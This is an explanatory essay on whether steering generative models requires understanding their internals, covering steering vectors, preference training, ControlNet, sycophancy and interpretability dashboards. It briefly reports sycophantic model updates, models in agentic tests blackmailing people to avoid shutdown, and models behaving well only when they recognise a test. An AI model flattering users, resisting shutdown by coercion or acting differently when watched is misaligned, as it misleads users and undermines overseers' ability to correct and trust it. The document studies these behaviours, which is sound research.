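# Must users understand a generative model's internals to steer it, or is specifying the desired output enough?

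## What it means to specify an output and what it means to understand a model

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, music or computer code from an input, usually a description in ordinary language. Steering a model means getting it to produce the output a person wants, whether by wording the request well, training the model further on chosen examples, or changing the intermediate numbers it computes. Researchers disagree about how much a person needs to know about a model's internals to steer it.

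According to the specification view, users can reliably control a model by saying or showing what output they want, if the model has had enough training on examples of what people mean. According to the opposing view, the understanding view, some kinds of control and communication require people to interpret the model's internals, the numbers inside it.

The dispute is fairly new because describing an outcome is a fairly new way to use most software. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive AI Alignment* that in older software, a user picks an operation, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, and the program carries it out. With a generative model, the user describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the model. Database queries have worked in a similar way for decades, but only within a narrow range of tasks.

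Someone building a chatbot for people going through a hard time might want its replies to be warm without flattering. Suppose a user writes that they have had a terrible month and will resign tomorrow to open a restaurant. A warm reply acknowledges the terrible month, while a flattering one calls the restaurant a brilliant idea. Most people can tell the difference when they see it, so this example is a fair test of whether specifying the desired output is enough.

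The request is ambiguous because *sycophancy*, the term researchers use for excessive agreement or flattery, covers several behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that politeness can resemble sycophancy while doing good, and that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. So the chatbot's builder has to decide which of these behaviours to rule out before any technique can help.

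### How a model turns input into output

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer performs two operations: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's list on its own. The layer adds the result of each operation to the list it received. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the list:

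h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs.

In this debate, a model's internals are its activations and its weights. The *activations* are the lists of numbers that the model computes while it handles one input, and they differ from input to input. The *weights* are the numbers inside the attention and feed-forward operations. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user types.

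Training begins with a large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), describes fine-tuning a pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses. Preference training usually follows, in which people judge which of two outputs is better. No one writes the weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that developers only have to design the training process, that they do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and that they almost never do.

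Many image models work by *diffusion*. The model starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a coherent image, guided by the user's description. The model is still a network with weights and activations, so the same vocabulary applies to it.

### Four places to act

The chatbot's builder can change the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. Chatbots usually have a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation and sets the character of the replies. Changing the prompt is the easiest way to steer the model and the only one open to most users, but it can have unintended effects. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to "be supportive", which may produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea.

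The builder could also specify warmth through the *training examples*, by collecting warm replies and fine-tuning the model on them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) did roughly this, and the models became less reliable and more sycophantic. The instructions for writing the warm examples called for empathy, reassurance and validation of feelings, and required every factual detail to stay unchanged. The examples therefore showed warm wording with the facts intact, but training on them changed more than the models' wording.

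A similar thing happened on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions as well as flattering people. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to both training techniques and system prompts among the remedies.

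The builder can also leave the prompt and the training alone and change the *activations* while the model is running, for instance by pushing them towards warmth at every token. Or the builder can edit the *weights* directly. Training changes the weights too, but an algorithm computes those changes from examples that a person chooses. In a direct edit, the person decides which weights to change, and so needs some idea of what they do.

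Something created in one of these places can be used in another. For example, a *neologism* is a new word added to a model's vocabulary. The model learns its meaning from training examples, and people can then use it in prompts like any other word.

### Finding a direction for a trait

Acting on activations requires a way to tell which of several thousand numbers relate to warmth. Examining the numbers one at a time doesn't help much, because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have had more success with *directions*. If each list of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is a list of the same length that specifies which way to move through that space. Models often represent a concept as a direction, and the activations lie farther along it when the concept is more strongly present. Sharkey and colleagues report good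 evidence that models represent some concepts this way, but also that some models do not represent every concept this way.

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average of a model's activations from another. Karny and colleagues did this for empathy in a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used a second model to write five pairs of contrasting system prompts, such as one that called for compassion and close listening and one that called for detachment and bare facts. They also used forty questions that invite an emotional answer, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under each of the ten prompts, which gave four hundred replies. A third model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for empathy, and the researchers kept replies to the compassionate prompts that scored above 50 and replies to the detached prompts that scored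 below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each reply, then over all the replies in each set, and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one. This gave one direction for each layer.

In a made-up example with three numbers instead of thousands, the compassionate average is (2, 5, 1) and the detached average is (1, 5, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (1, 0, −2). The middle number is 0 because it is the same in both averages.

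A *steering vector* is a direction put to use. During a run, the program adds it to the activations at a chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

If the old activation is (1.5, 4, 2) and the strength is 0.5, the new activation is (2, 4, 1). A negative strength moves the activation in the opposite direction. *Persona Matters* (2026) built vectors for seven traits in much the same way and applied them about halfway through the model's layers, where earlier work had found steering most effective.

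The same direction can also be used to measure a trait. Multiplying an activation by the direction, number by number, and adding up the products gives a *trait score*, which measures how far the activation points along the direction. In the toy case, steering raises the score from −2.5 to 0. Researchers usually rescale such scores to compare one trait with another. Karny and colleagues computed the scores from the last token of a system prompt, before any conversation began, and showed them to users on a *dashboard*, a display beside the chatbot.

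A direction's meaning depends on the two sets of replies used to compute it. If compassionate replies also contain more praise and agreement than detached ones, an empathy vector will also add flattery. Someone who wants warmth without flattery would do better to contrast warm, candid replies with warm, flattering ones.

There is evidence that a model's activations can support such a fine distinction. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple problems along with a user's claim about the answer, such as "18 − 12 is 5". They found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. In the early layers of one model, the two agreement directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to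 about 0.07. The praise direction stayed distinct from both throughout the layers. Adding one of these directions to the activations mostly changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the others.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also computed a sycophancy direction as a difference of averages, but the direction captured agreement in general. It came from casually worded conversations, in which the model gave in to users 93% of the time. When the wording was neutral, the model gave in only 5% of the time, yet steering against the direction in those conversations reduced its agreement with correct factual claims by 30%. Subtracting averages can isolate flattery, but researchers have to test the resulting vector on honest agreement before trusting its label.

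A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the user's presumed age, from a model's activations. Unlike a difference of averages, it has to be trained, and it needs more labelled examples. Because a probe detects correlation, it may pick up a property that the model doesn't use in composing its reply.

Unlike probes and averages, which start from a concept that a person has in mind, a *sparse autoencoder* starts from the activations. It is a network with two layers. The first, the encoder, converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. The second, the decoder, approximately rebuilds the original activations from the nonzero features. Each feature has its own direction. People, or other models, then label each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. The features may not include one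 that matches the concept a user cares about.

### The refrigerator with two dials

Maneesh Agrawala, a computer scientist at Stanford University, uses a refrigerator in his lectures to show what goes wrong when people misunderstand the system they are trying to control. The example comes from the psychologist and design writer Donald Norman, who describes in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) owning a refrigerator with two compartments and two dials, one labelled for the freezer and one for the fresh food. It had one thermostat and one cooling unit. One dial set the thermostat, and the other set how much of the cold air went to each side. Anyone reading the labels would instead conclude that each dial set the temperature of its own compartment.

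Suppose the freezer is too cold and the fresh food is at the right temperature. In simplified terms, the refrigerator delivers ten units of cold, six to the freezer and four to the food, and the owner wants five and four. The owner turns down the freezer dial until the freezer gets five. If that dial controls the total, the food now gets only 3.3 units and the milk spoils. If it controls the split, the food gets five and the lettuce freezes. The owner needs to cut the total to nine and raise the food's share from 40% to about 44%, which takes both dials. The manual advises waiting twenty-four hours after each adjustment for the temperature to settle.

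The owner has a very clear goal, but that does not help. This is the simplest form of the intuition behind the view that users must understand a model to steer it. A prompt that asks for support is like the freezer dial, because it appears to control only how supportive the model is but also affects how much the model flatters.

Norman, however, learned how his refrigerator worked and still could not set it, because nothing showed which dial did what. An essay about conceptual models on the website Essence of Software goes further and argues that the real problem was unsuitable controls, not his false idea of how the refrigerator worked. It says the refrigerator would still be a nuisance to set if the dials were correctly labeled as overall coldness and the ratio between compartments. That seems mostly right, though correct labels would at least have told Norman which dial was which. The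 essay's preferred example is a room thermostat, which many people turn all the way up because they believe the room will heat faster. It will not, and learning this is enough to solve the problem, because a person can then simply set the temperature once.

Norman solved the problem by getting another refrigerator, with two independent controls marked in degrees. He needed no theory of refrigeration to use it, though its engineers needed one to design it.

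### Who has to understand, and how much

As the refrigerator example shows, it is confusing to ask whether people must understand a model to steer it without saying which people. The question could be about the user, the maker of the user's controls, or anyone at all, and the answers can differ.

Users often don't need to understand a model's internals to steer it. Even Terry and colleagues, who favor giving people more control over how a model works, accept that users can often have meaningful control without low-level understanding. What the makers of controls need to understand depends on the control. A company that offers a text box can rely on training, but one that offers a warmth slider built on a steering vector has to access the model's activations, find a direction for warmth and check what else it affects.

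The broadest form of the question is whether anyone must understand the model, and it comes up most in work on safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable systems. The plan relies first on good oversight and training, and then on monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails. It includes interpretability as a way to strengthen these measures, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can control a model without understanding it.

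A person can therefore hold the understanding view and still think that ordinary users do not need to know anything about activations. The two camps disagree partly because one is talking about users and the other about engineers.

People also mean different things by understanding. The shallowest kind is knowing what the controls do. Norman thinks this is enough for everyday things, and that users can ignore the physics and learn only "the relationship between the controls and the outcomes". He adds that they need more when something goes wrong or the situation is new.

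A deeper kind of understanding is knowing roughly how the system is built. A refrigerator owner has this understanding if they know that two compartments share one cooling unit, as does a chatbot user who knows that the model produces one token at a time and that a hidden system prompt comes before the conversation. This knowledge does not have to be complete. Norman notes that drivers, mechanics and designers have different pictures of how a hybrid car's brakes recover energy, each suited to their job.

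The deepest level of understanding is knowing the full mechanism, which for a neural network means being able to explain how its weights produce its behaviour. Researchers have come close to this for very small models. One such model had learned addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might. Researchers worked this out only after the model had learned the task, and it took considerable effort. Nobody has a comparable account of a whole commercial chatbot.

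Sharkey and colleagues define a person as understanding a network's decision-making to the extent that they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, the maker of a steering vector has some understanding of the model, since they can use the vector to change the output. But this understanding is shallower than one might expect from the mathematics. The maker knows that adding the vector makes replies warmer, but may not know how the later layers produce that effect. The maker also found the vector by collecting examples of the wanted output and its opposite. This is much like what the specification view recommends, except that the examples are used to produce a vector instead of new weights.

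### Saying what, guiding how and checking the result

Terry and colleagues divide the problem of *alignment*, getting an AI system to do what people intend, into three parts that help to classify these activities. They consider a single user with a single task. The user and the system have to agree on what to produce, and they may also have to agree on how to produce it. The user also has to be able to check the result.

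Agreeing on what to produce is hard because requests leave so much out. Someone who asks a coding assistant for a to-do app has not specified the programming language, the platform or the features. The assistant can help by restating the request in detail before it starts, or by asking questions. Tools can also teach users about the system. For example, the image generator Midjourney has a command that takes a picture and returns four prompts describing it, from which users can learn how to word their own. *Steerability*, how well users can get a model to produce a particular output that it is able to produce, depends a good deal on agreeing on what that output should be.

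Guiding how the model works can mean choosing which sources it may draw on, or intervening partway through. A research system called PromptPaint lets a user give an image model one prompt for the first third of the process and another for the rest. The user needs to know that the picture emerges in stages, but doesn't need to know anything about the weights. When the real process is too unfamiliar for users to work with, a system can offer a stand-in, which Terry and colleagues call a *surrogate process*. For example, one spreadsheet tool turns the code it has generated into plain-language steps, which the user edits and sends back to produce new code. Steering vectors and direct edits to the weights are also ways of guiding how the model works.

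A picture is easy to check because a person can judge it at a glance, while several hundred lines of code are hard to check. The builder of the supportive chatbot can read a single reply in seconds, whereas Norman had to wait a day to check his refrigerator. But the unwanted behaviour may appear only in certain conversations after release, and the users in those conversations are poorly placed to catch it because flattery is pleasant to receive. OpenAI's thumbs-up data came from such users. According to Futurism, expert testers had also reported concerns about the model's behaviour, but the company released the update anyway.

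## The case that training on examples of intent is enough

The specification view defines control only in terms of a model's inputs and outputs. In *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, the slides for a research talk, Hase calls a model controllable "if we can specify certain outputs for certain inputs". The specification can be formal, such as a required probability for a particular output, or informal, such as a rule that the model should never produce text that harms its readers. The builder of the supportive chatbot specifies informally that whenever a user describes a hard time, the reply should be warm and should not flatter.

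By this definition, understanding a model is at most a means of controlling it. Suppose a builder makes two chatbots that give the same replies, with the same probabilities, to every possible message, but people can follow the calculations inside only one of them. The builder controls both equally. Knowing how the first one works might have saved the builder time, but any other method that produced the same replies would have worked as well.

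Hase also values interpretability, which he defines separately as people's ability to form accurate beliefs about the chain of causes that leads to an output. To check a claim about a model's behaviour, he says, people can prove it, test it on contrasting inputs or rely on an explanation of how the model works, and the explanation could be the easiest of the three. It could also help people find inputs that nobody had thought to test. Someone who thinks specifying the desired output is enough can accept all this, because the explanation is still used to predict or check outputs.

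### Learning from answers

A model that has only learned to continue text may not carry out a request. Asked for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, it might continue with the titles of five more articles from an imaginary advice website. *Instruction tuning* addresses this by fine-tuning the model on pairs of requests and good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

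The researchers hired about forty contractors. At first the contractors had to invent requests as well as answer them, because people who used GPT-3 rarely phrased their input as instructions. Later, most requests came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT. The contractors wrote the answer they thought each customer wanted and skipped requests that were too unclear. This first set contained about 13,000 requests.

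For each pair, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the written answer, one token at a time:

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the answer | request and earlier tokens)

This is the same calculation that the model went through in its original training on text. Only the text is different.

### Learning from comparisons

Some qualities, probably including warmth without flattery, are easier to recognise than to write down. In *preference training*, people therefore judge replies instead of describing what they want. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors four to nine replies to the same request and asked them to rank the replies. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives thirty-six. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 requests.

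They then trained a *reward model*, a second network that takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, the reward. For one pair of replies, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(reward of preferred reply − reward of rejected reply)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two rewards is the predicted log odds that a person would prefer the first reply, so σ of the difference is the predicted probability. With more than two replies, the loss is the average over all pairs.

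In the example of the user who plans to resign and open a restaurant, a contractor prefers a warm, candid reply to a flattering one, but the reward model gives the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the predicted probability that the contractor prefers the candid reply is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. If training swaps the two rewards, the difference becomes 0.8, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. The loss pushes the difference up with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability, which falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The pairs that the reward model gets wrong therefore change it the most.

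In the last stage, the language model writes replies to new requests, about 31,000 of them in this case, and the reward model scores each reply. No person labels anything at this stage. The algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score, with a penalty for drifting away from the instruction-tuned model:

score = reward − β × log(new probability of the reply / old probability)

If β is 0.1 and the candid reply has become twenty times as probable as before, the penalty is about 0.3. Subtracting it from the reward of 1.2 leaves a score of 0.9. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd replies that happen to get high rewards.

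Later methods are simpler. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several that don't need a separate reward model. One is direct preference optimization, which builds its loss from the same formula for pairwise preferences. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only a judgment of whether a single output is desirable, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The contractors read requests and replies but never looked at the model's activations, and their judgments were the only information about human intent used in the loss. Yet the contractors who judged the results preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The requests in this test came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training.

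Prompting alone did not make GPT-3 match InstructGPT. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of every request to GPT-3. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the winning text.

### Sketches, poses and edits

It is hard to specify in words where a dancer's left arm should go. Researchers have extended the same approach to images by training models on pairs in which one item is a picture.

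Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced ControlNet, which lets an image model follow a sketch, a depth map or a pose. (Agrawala is the same computer scientist who lectures on the refrigerator.) The training pairs were cheap to make. A program took an existing photograph and extracted, for example, a stick figure showing the position of each limb. The stick figure and a caption became the input, and the original photograph became the wanted output. During training, the model sees the photograph with noise added and has to predict the noise:

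loss = | noise − predicted noise(noisy photograph, step, caption, stick figure) |²

The stick figure helps the model predict the noise, so training pushes the model to use it. The researchers left the original image model unchanged and trained a copy of part of it to take in the stick figure. The layers joining the copy to the original started with all their weights at zero, so the copy had no effect at first. The method worked with fewer than 50,000 pairs and with more than a million. The model began to follow the extra picture quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 training steps.

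ControlNet's designers had to know how the image model was built to choose which part to copy and where to attach the copy, but they did not need to know how the model's trained weights represent an arm.

Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2023) trained InstructPix2Pix to edit pictures by following written instructions. Each training example consisted of a picture, an instruction such as "have her ride a dragon", and the edited picture. No large collection of such examples existed, so the researchers made one. They wrote 700 caption edits by hand, fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to write many more, and used an image model to generate the before and after pictures, which gave them more than 450,000 examples. The trained model could edit real photographs, although all its training pictures were synthetic.

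The example slightly weakens the case for specification. An image model asked for a girl on a horse and then a girl on a dragon will usually draw two different girls. To keep the pictures alike, the researchers reused some of the model's attention values from the first picture while generating the second. They controlled the finished editor through examples, but made those examples by intervening in another model's activations.

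Users of current image models rarely see this machinery. Since 2025, systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4o image generation and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext have accepted a picture together with a written instruction, without needing a separate add-on for each kind of control.

### Cars and corporations

Towards Data Science's *AI Explained Easily* (2020) compares users of AI, who need not know its mechanics, to people who drive cars without knowing how engines work. A self-driving car is a closer parallel to a generative model, because the person states only the outcome. Shah and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that such a car combines full automation with a high degree of human control, because the passenger chooses the destination and can tell the car to stop at any point.

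The car analogy works well for users but poorly for makers, since nobody understands a large language model as well as engineers understand an engine. Drivers also rely on some information about the car's internal state, such as its fuel level, even if they know nothing about combustion. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) points out that early fuel gauges swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel left.

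The computer scientist Boaz Barak applies a version of the argument to a model's makers too. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he calls interpretability "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". He argues that people already align corporations and complicated software without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. Warwick Business School similarly argues that people trust one another without understanding one another's neurons, because others can justify themselves and behave consistently.

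Barak's comparison with corporations is better than the one with cars, since no engineer designed the inner workings of a corporation or a generative model in detail. But corporations are made up of people, and regulators know a good deal about what people want and fear. They can also demand a company's accounts and question its staff. It is not obvious that a specification would work as well without such knowledge of the system.

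Barak also suspects that the concepts and algorithms inside models are messy, so any description simple enough for a person to grasp will be wrong in some cases. If a use requires a model to behave correctly 99.999% of the time, a simple description may not be accurate enough to steer or monitor it. He thinks reliability matters more than interpretability for safety and control. He grants that interpretability is useful for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception, and that he may be wrong about whether it is necessary.

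### The record of training by example

Most of the control that people have over deployed products came from prompts and training, and OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy included both. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay that defends interpretability research, describes post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning and preference training, as one of the most influential and best-resourced areas of AI research. Those resources partly explain why so much control has come from training, since a method that receives most of the money will probably produce most of the results.

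Shah and colleagues expect interpretability research at Google DeepMind to have its comparative advantage in understanding, because the "vast majority of ML techniques focus on control." A developer who wants to change what a model does can already choose among many methods, and a new one based on internals has to outperform them. *WASD* (2026) notes that steering through activations can badly damage accuracy and coherence, and sometimes does worse than a simple prompt. A developer who wants to know why a model did something has far fewer alternatives. Shah and colleagues are advising on where to spend research effort, and they also say in the same plan that a system gets easier to control as people understand it better.

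Training by example also doesn't require knowing how a particular model works. Ouyang and colleagues used the same procedure on models of three sizes, and a company can reuse its examples when it replaces its model. Knowledge of a model's internals is harder to reuse. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a steering direction found for one model or task may not work reliably on another.

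More examples generally help, but they have to resemble what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the largest GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. Both models did slightly worse on customers' requests than the model trained on the contractors' answers to some 13,000 prompts. The public collections were weighted towards classification and question answering, because software can grade those automatically. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

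Some newer evidence suggests that the approach has kept working as models have improved. Jan Leike, one of the team leads behind InstructGPT, now at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that "simple interventions are very effective" at making models behave better. Anthropic found that its models sometimes took harmful actions when working as agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. It added example answers, more training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, he writes, the problem fell to essentially zero. Leike adds that making an evil version of Claude would also be pretty easy, which is another sign of control on Hase's definition.

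Anthropic steered the model with examples and used its internals to help check the result. It measured overall alignment with automated audits, in which one model probes another with invented scenarios and a third judges how it responded. A model that recognises a test might behave well only for the test, so Anthropic used methods that read internals to estimate the size of this effect. The estimated effect was fairly small compared with the improvement in alignment.

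Leike also warns that writing good examples, or judging which of two outputs is better, will become much harder once people can no longer read and understand what models produce. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is a little more hopeful. He thinks models have arguably already passed the level at which human supervision alone could keep them safe, but that alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models. He also thinks more capable models follow their specifications better, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. His graphs show his intuitions, not measurements. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says that most current language models are "pretty well aligned".

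### Critics of mechanistic interpretability

The specification view gets some support from critics of *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the units and circuits in a model that carry out a task. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that it has produced almost nothing useful in more than a decade and that "we do not need mechanistic understanding to make progress on safety".

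Their main argument is that no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind can fully describe a large model. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, a far smaller model could do the same job. The details left out will mostly concern unusual cases, in which safety problems often arise. They compare the field unfavourably with meteorology, which forecasts the weather without tracking each molecule.

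The weather comparison seems fair, but the essay overstates what its argument about size proves. Someone who wants to stop a chatbot from flattering people needs to know about flattery, not the whole model, and a short explanation might cover that well enough. The essay's practical examples are more persuasive. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the units in a model called Chinchilla that were involved in one task, and those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

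Hendrycks and Hiscott still think that people should study and change a model's internals, so they don't really hold the specification view. They favour *representation engineering*, which works with patterns across many units, such as the empathy direction described earlier, without tracing individual circuits.

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* comes closer to the specification view, because it proposes judging any account of a model by how well it predicts behaviour. In a pilot on a small model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, a probe of the model's activations did no better than chance on unfamiliar kinds of data, while predictions based on its observable behaviour remained good. A pilot on one model cannot settle much, but it shows that evidence from a model's internals is not automatically better than evidence from its behaviour.

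### Requests that nobody thought to collect

One objection to training by example is that the examples cover only the intents someone thought to collect. The chatbot's builder might gather hundreds of conversations about lost jobs and failed relationships, but a user might write that they have stopped taking their heart medication because it makes them feel old. If no example resembles this, it is unclear what response the training has specified.

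Defenders of the specification view reply that models generalise to instructions unlike those in their training examples. InstructGPT gave early evidence for this. Its training data were more than 96% English and contained very little code, yet it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues report these as observations from trying the model out, which do not show how often it succeeded.

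A later experiment suggests why models can generalise from examples. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on one narrow kind of task, such as writing poems. The models then followed very different requests, such as for recipes, without answering in verse. The poems cannot have taught the models what a recipe is, so the models had plausibly already learned from their original training text how requests and answers go together, and a few examples were enough to bring this out. If so, the examples do not have to cover every intent, because people have expressed most intents somewhere in that text.

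Barak wants models to extend written specifications in a similar way. A model should follow the specification precisely where it is clear, and otherwise do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He thinks current models already simulate ordinary people fairly well, but says nobody yet knows how to guarantee the level of compliance that high-stakes uses require. Shah and colleagues express a similar hope about *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it. They suggest that developers might instil it entirely through their choice of training data and rewards, and that it might then carry over to new situations, though it need not arise by default.

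More recent tests show that generalisation is uneven. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new kinds of constraint on a reply that a program can check, such as how often a certain word must appear. Most models did well on the constraints in an established benchmark but much worse on the new ones, apparently because their developers had trained them for the familiar kinds. Further training improved the models' performance on unseen constraints, and more varied constraints in the training data helped.

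That result supports both sides to some extent. The models had learned less about following instructions in general than their benchmark scores suggested, but the remedy was more training of the same kind, and nobody had to examine the models' internals to find it. A model may also generalize in ways its builder didn't intend, as happened when training for warmth made models less reliable. The builder of the supportive chatbot would probably gain more from adding a few conversations about medication, debt and bereavement than from adding another hundred about lost jobs.

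## The case that reading internals opens new ways to communicate with models

Instruction tuning and preference training carry information from people to a model, but most users get information back only through the model's replies. People who hold the understanding view think these replies leave out things a user needs to know. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argue that "text is not all you need". They think that since cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, a chatbot, which is far more complicated, should show some of its internal state on a dashboard beside the conversation.

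### Gauges for a chatbot

The proposal rests on the conjectures that neural networks contain *world models*, which are representations of parts of the world that people can interpret, and that users would benefit from seeing a simplified version of them. Similarly, a Tesla's touchscreen shows the road ahead as the car's sensors have detected it. Tesla's engineers designed that representation, whereas a language model would have formed its own during training. Viégas and Wattenberg expect nearly every chatbot to have a *User Model* of the person typing and a *System Model* of the chatbot itself.

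Their best example of a User Model comes from Portuguese, where speakers usually have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they address. In one conversation, ChatGPT used the masculine while helping a user choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to the feminine when the user mentioned a dress. In English, the same assumption about the user's gender could have shaped the advice without showing in the grammar.

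Such assumptions matter more when the stakes are higher. If the user who has stopped taking heart medication is 85 and the chatbot's activations represent a 45-year-old, the reply could be warm and candid but still unsuitable, and the user could not easily find out why.

The System Model could be useful in a similar way. It might include a feature that indicates whether the model is producing fiction or fact, or one related to deception. Viégas and Wattenberg avoid the term "self-model" because they do not mean that a chatbot is conscious.

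Reading a chatbot's internals may tell users things they couldn't learn by asking it. Viégas and Wattenberg respond to the objection that language can already express anything by pointing out that people also learn a lot from one another's smiles and drumming fingers. They allow that asking a chatbot the right questions might reveal something too. In *Dashboards for AI*, an updated version of the essay, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) add that there may be information about a system's internal processes that it "cannot or will not express". This seems a stronger reason to look at internals, because a chatbot's account of itself is one more output, and training that makes it flatter people could also affect its answer when someone asks whether it is flattering them.

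In 2023 the case was mostly conjecture. Viégas and Wattenberg called it "tentative and untested", and they had found no specific evidence of a User Model or a System Model in any large system. They accepted that ChatGPT's change of gender was weak evidence, since a program that only tracked which words tend to follow which might do the same. By 2025 their own laboratory had built a prototype dashboard. Their case doesn't require the whole network to be interpretable, because even a display of a few dimensions that affect the replies would be useful.

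The display can be useful even if it contains errors. When a Tesla waits at a traffic light, the cars on its screen sometimes jump between lanes, so the driver can see that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. Similarly, if a chatbot's display wavered between "adult" and "child", the user would know to clarify.

Some readings would be unwelcome even if correct. A programmer might not enjoy seeing a coding assistant's estimate of their skill, and automatic guesses about gender also cause problems. A malicious user could watch the readings while trying to push the chatbot into a harmful state. Viégas and Wattenberg compare the display to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go but makes driving safer overall. They expect monitoring to lead to control, as it did in aviation, where the altimeter and the artificial horizon made aircraft much easier to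 fly safely.

### Concepts without a common word

A dashboard with a dial for age assumes that the model represents age in roughly the way people think of it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the opposite expectation. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People and machines have different concepts.
2. To control a machine, people have to communicate concepts to it, and to understand a machine, they have to learn its concepts.
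3. People can communicate a concept efficiently only when both sides have a word for it.

Therefore the vocabulary that people and machines share limits how well people can control machines, and better control requires new words.

A concept here can be a category, a way of evaluating something or a skill. Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as two overlapping circles. The overlap contains concepts that both people and machines have, and the rest of each circle contains concepts that only one has. They expect that even the shared concepts would differ on close inspection. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways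 nobody has yet worked out.

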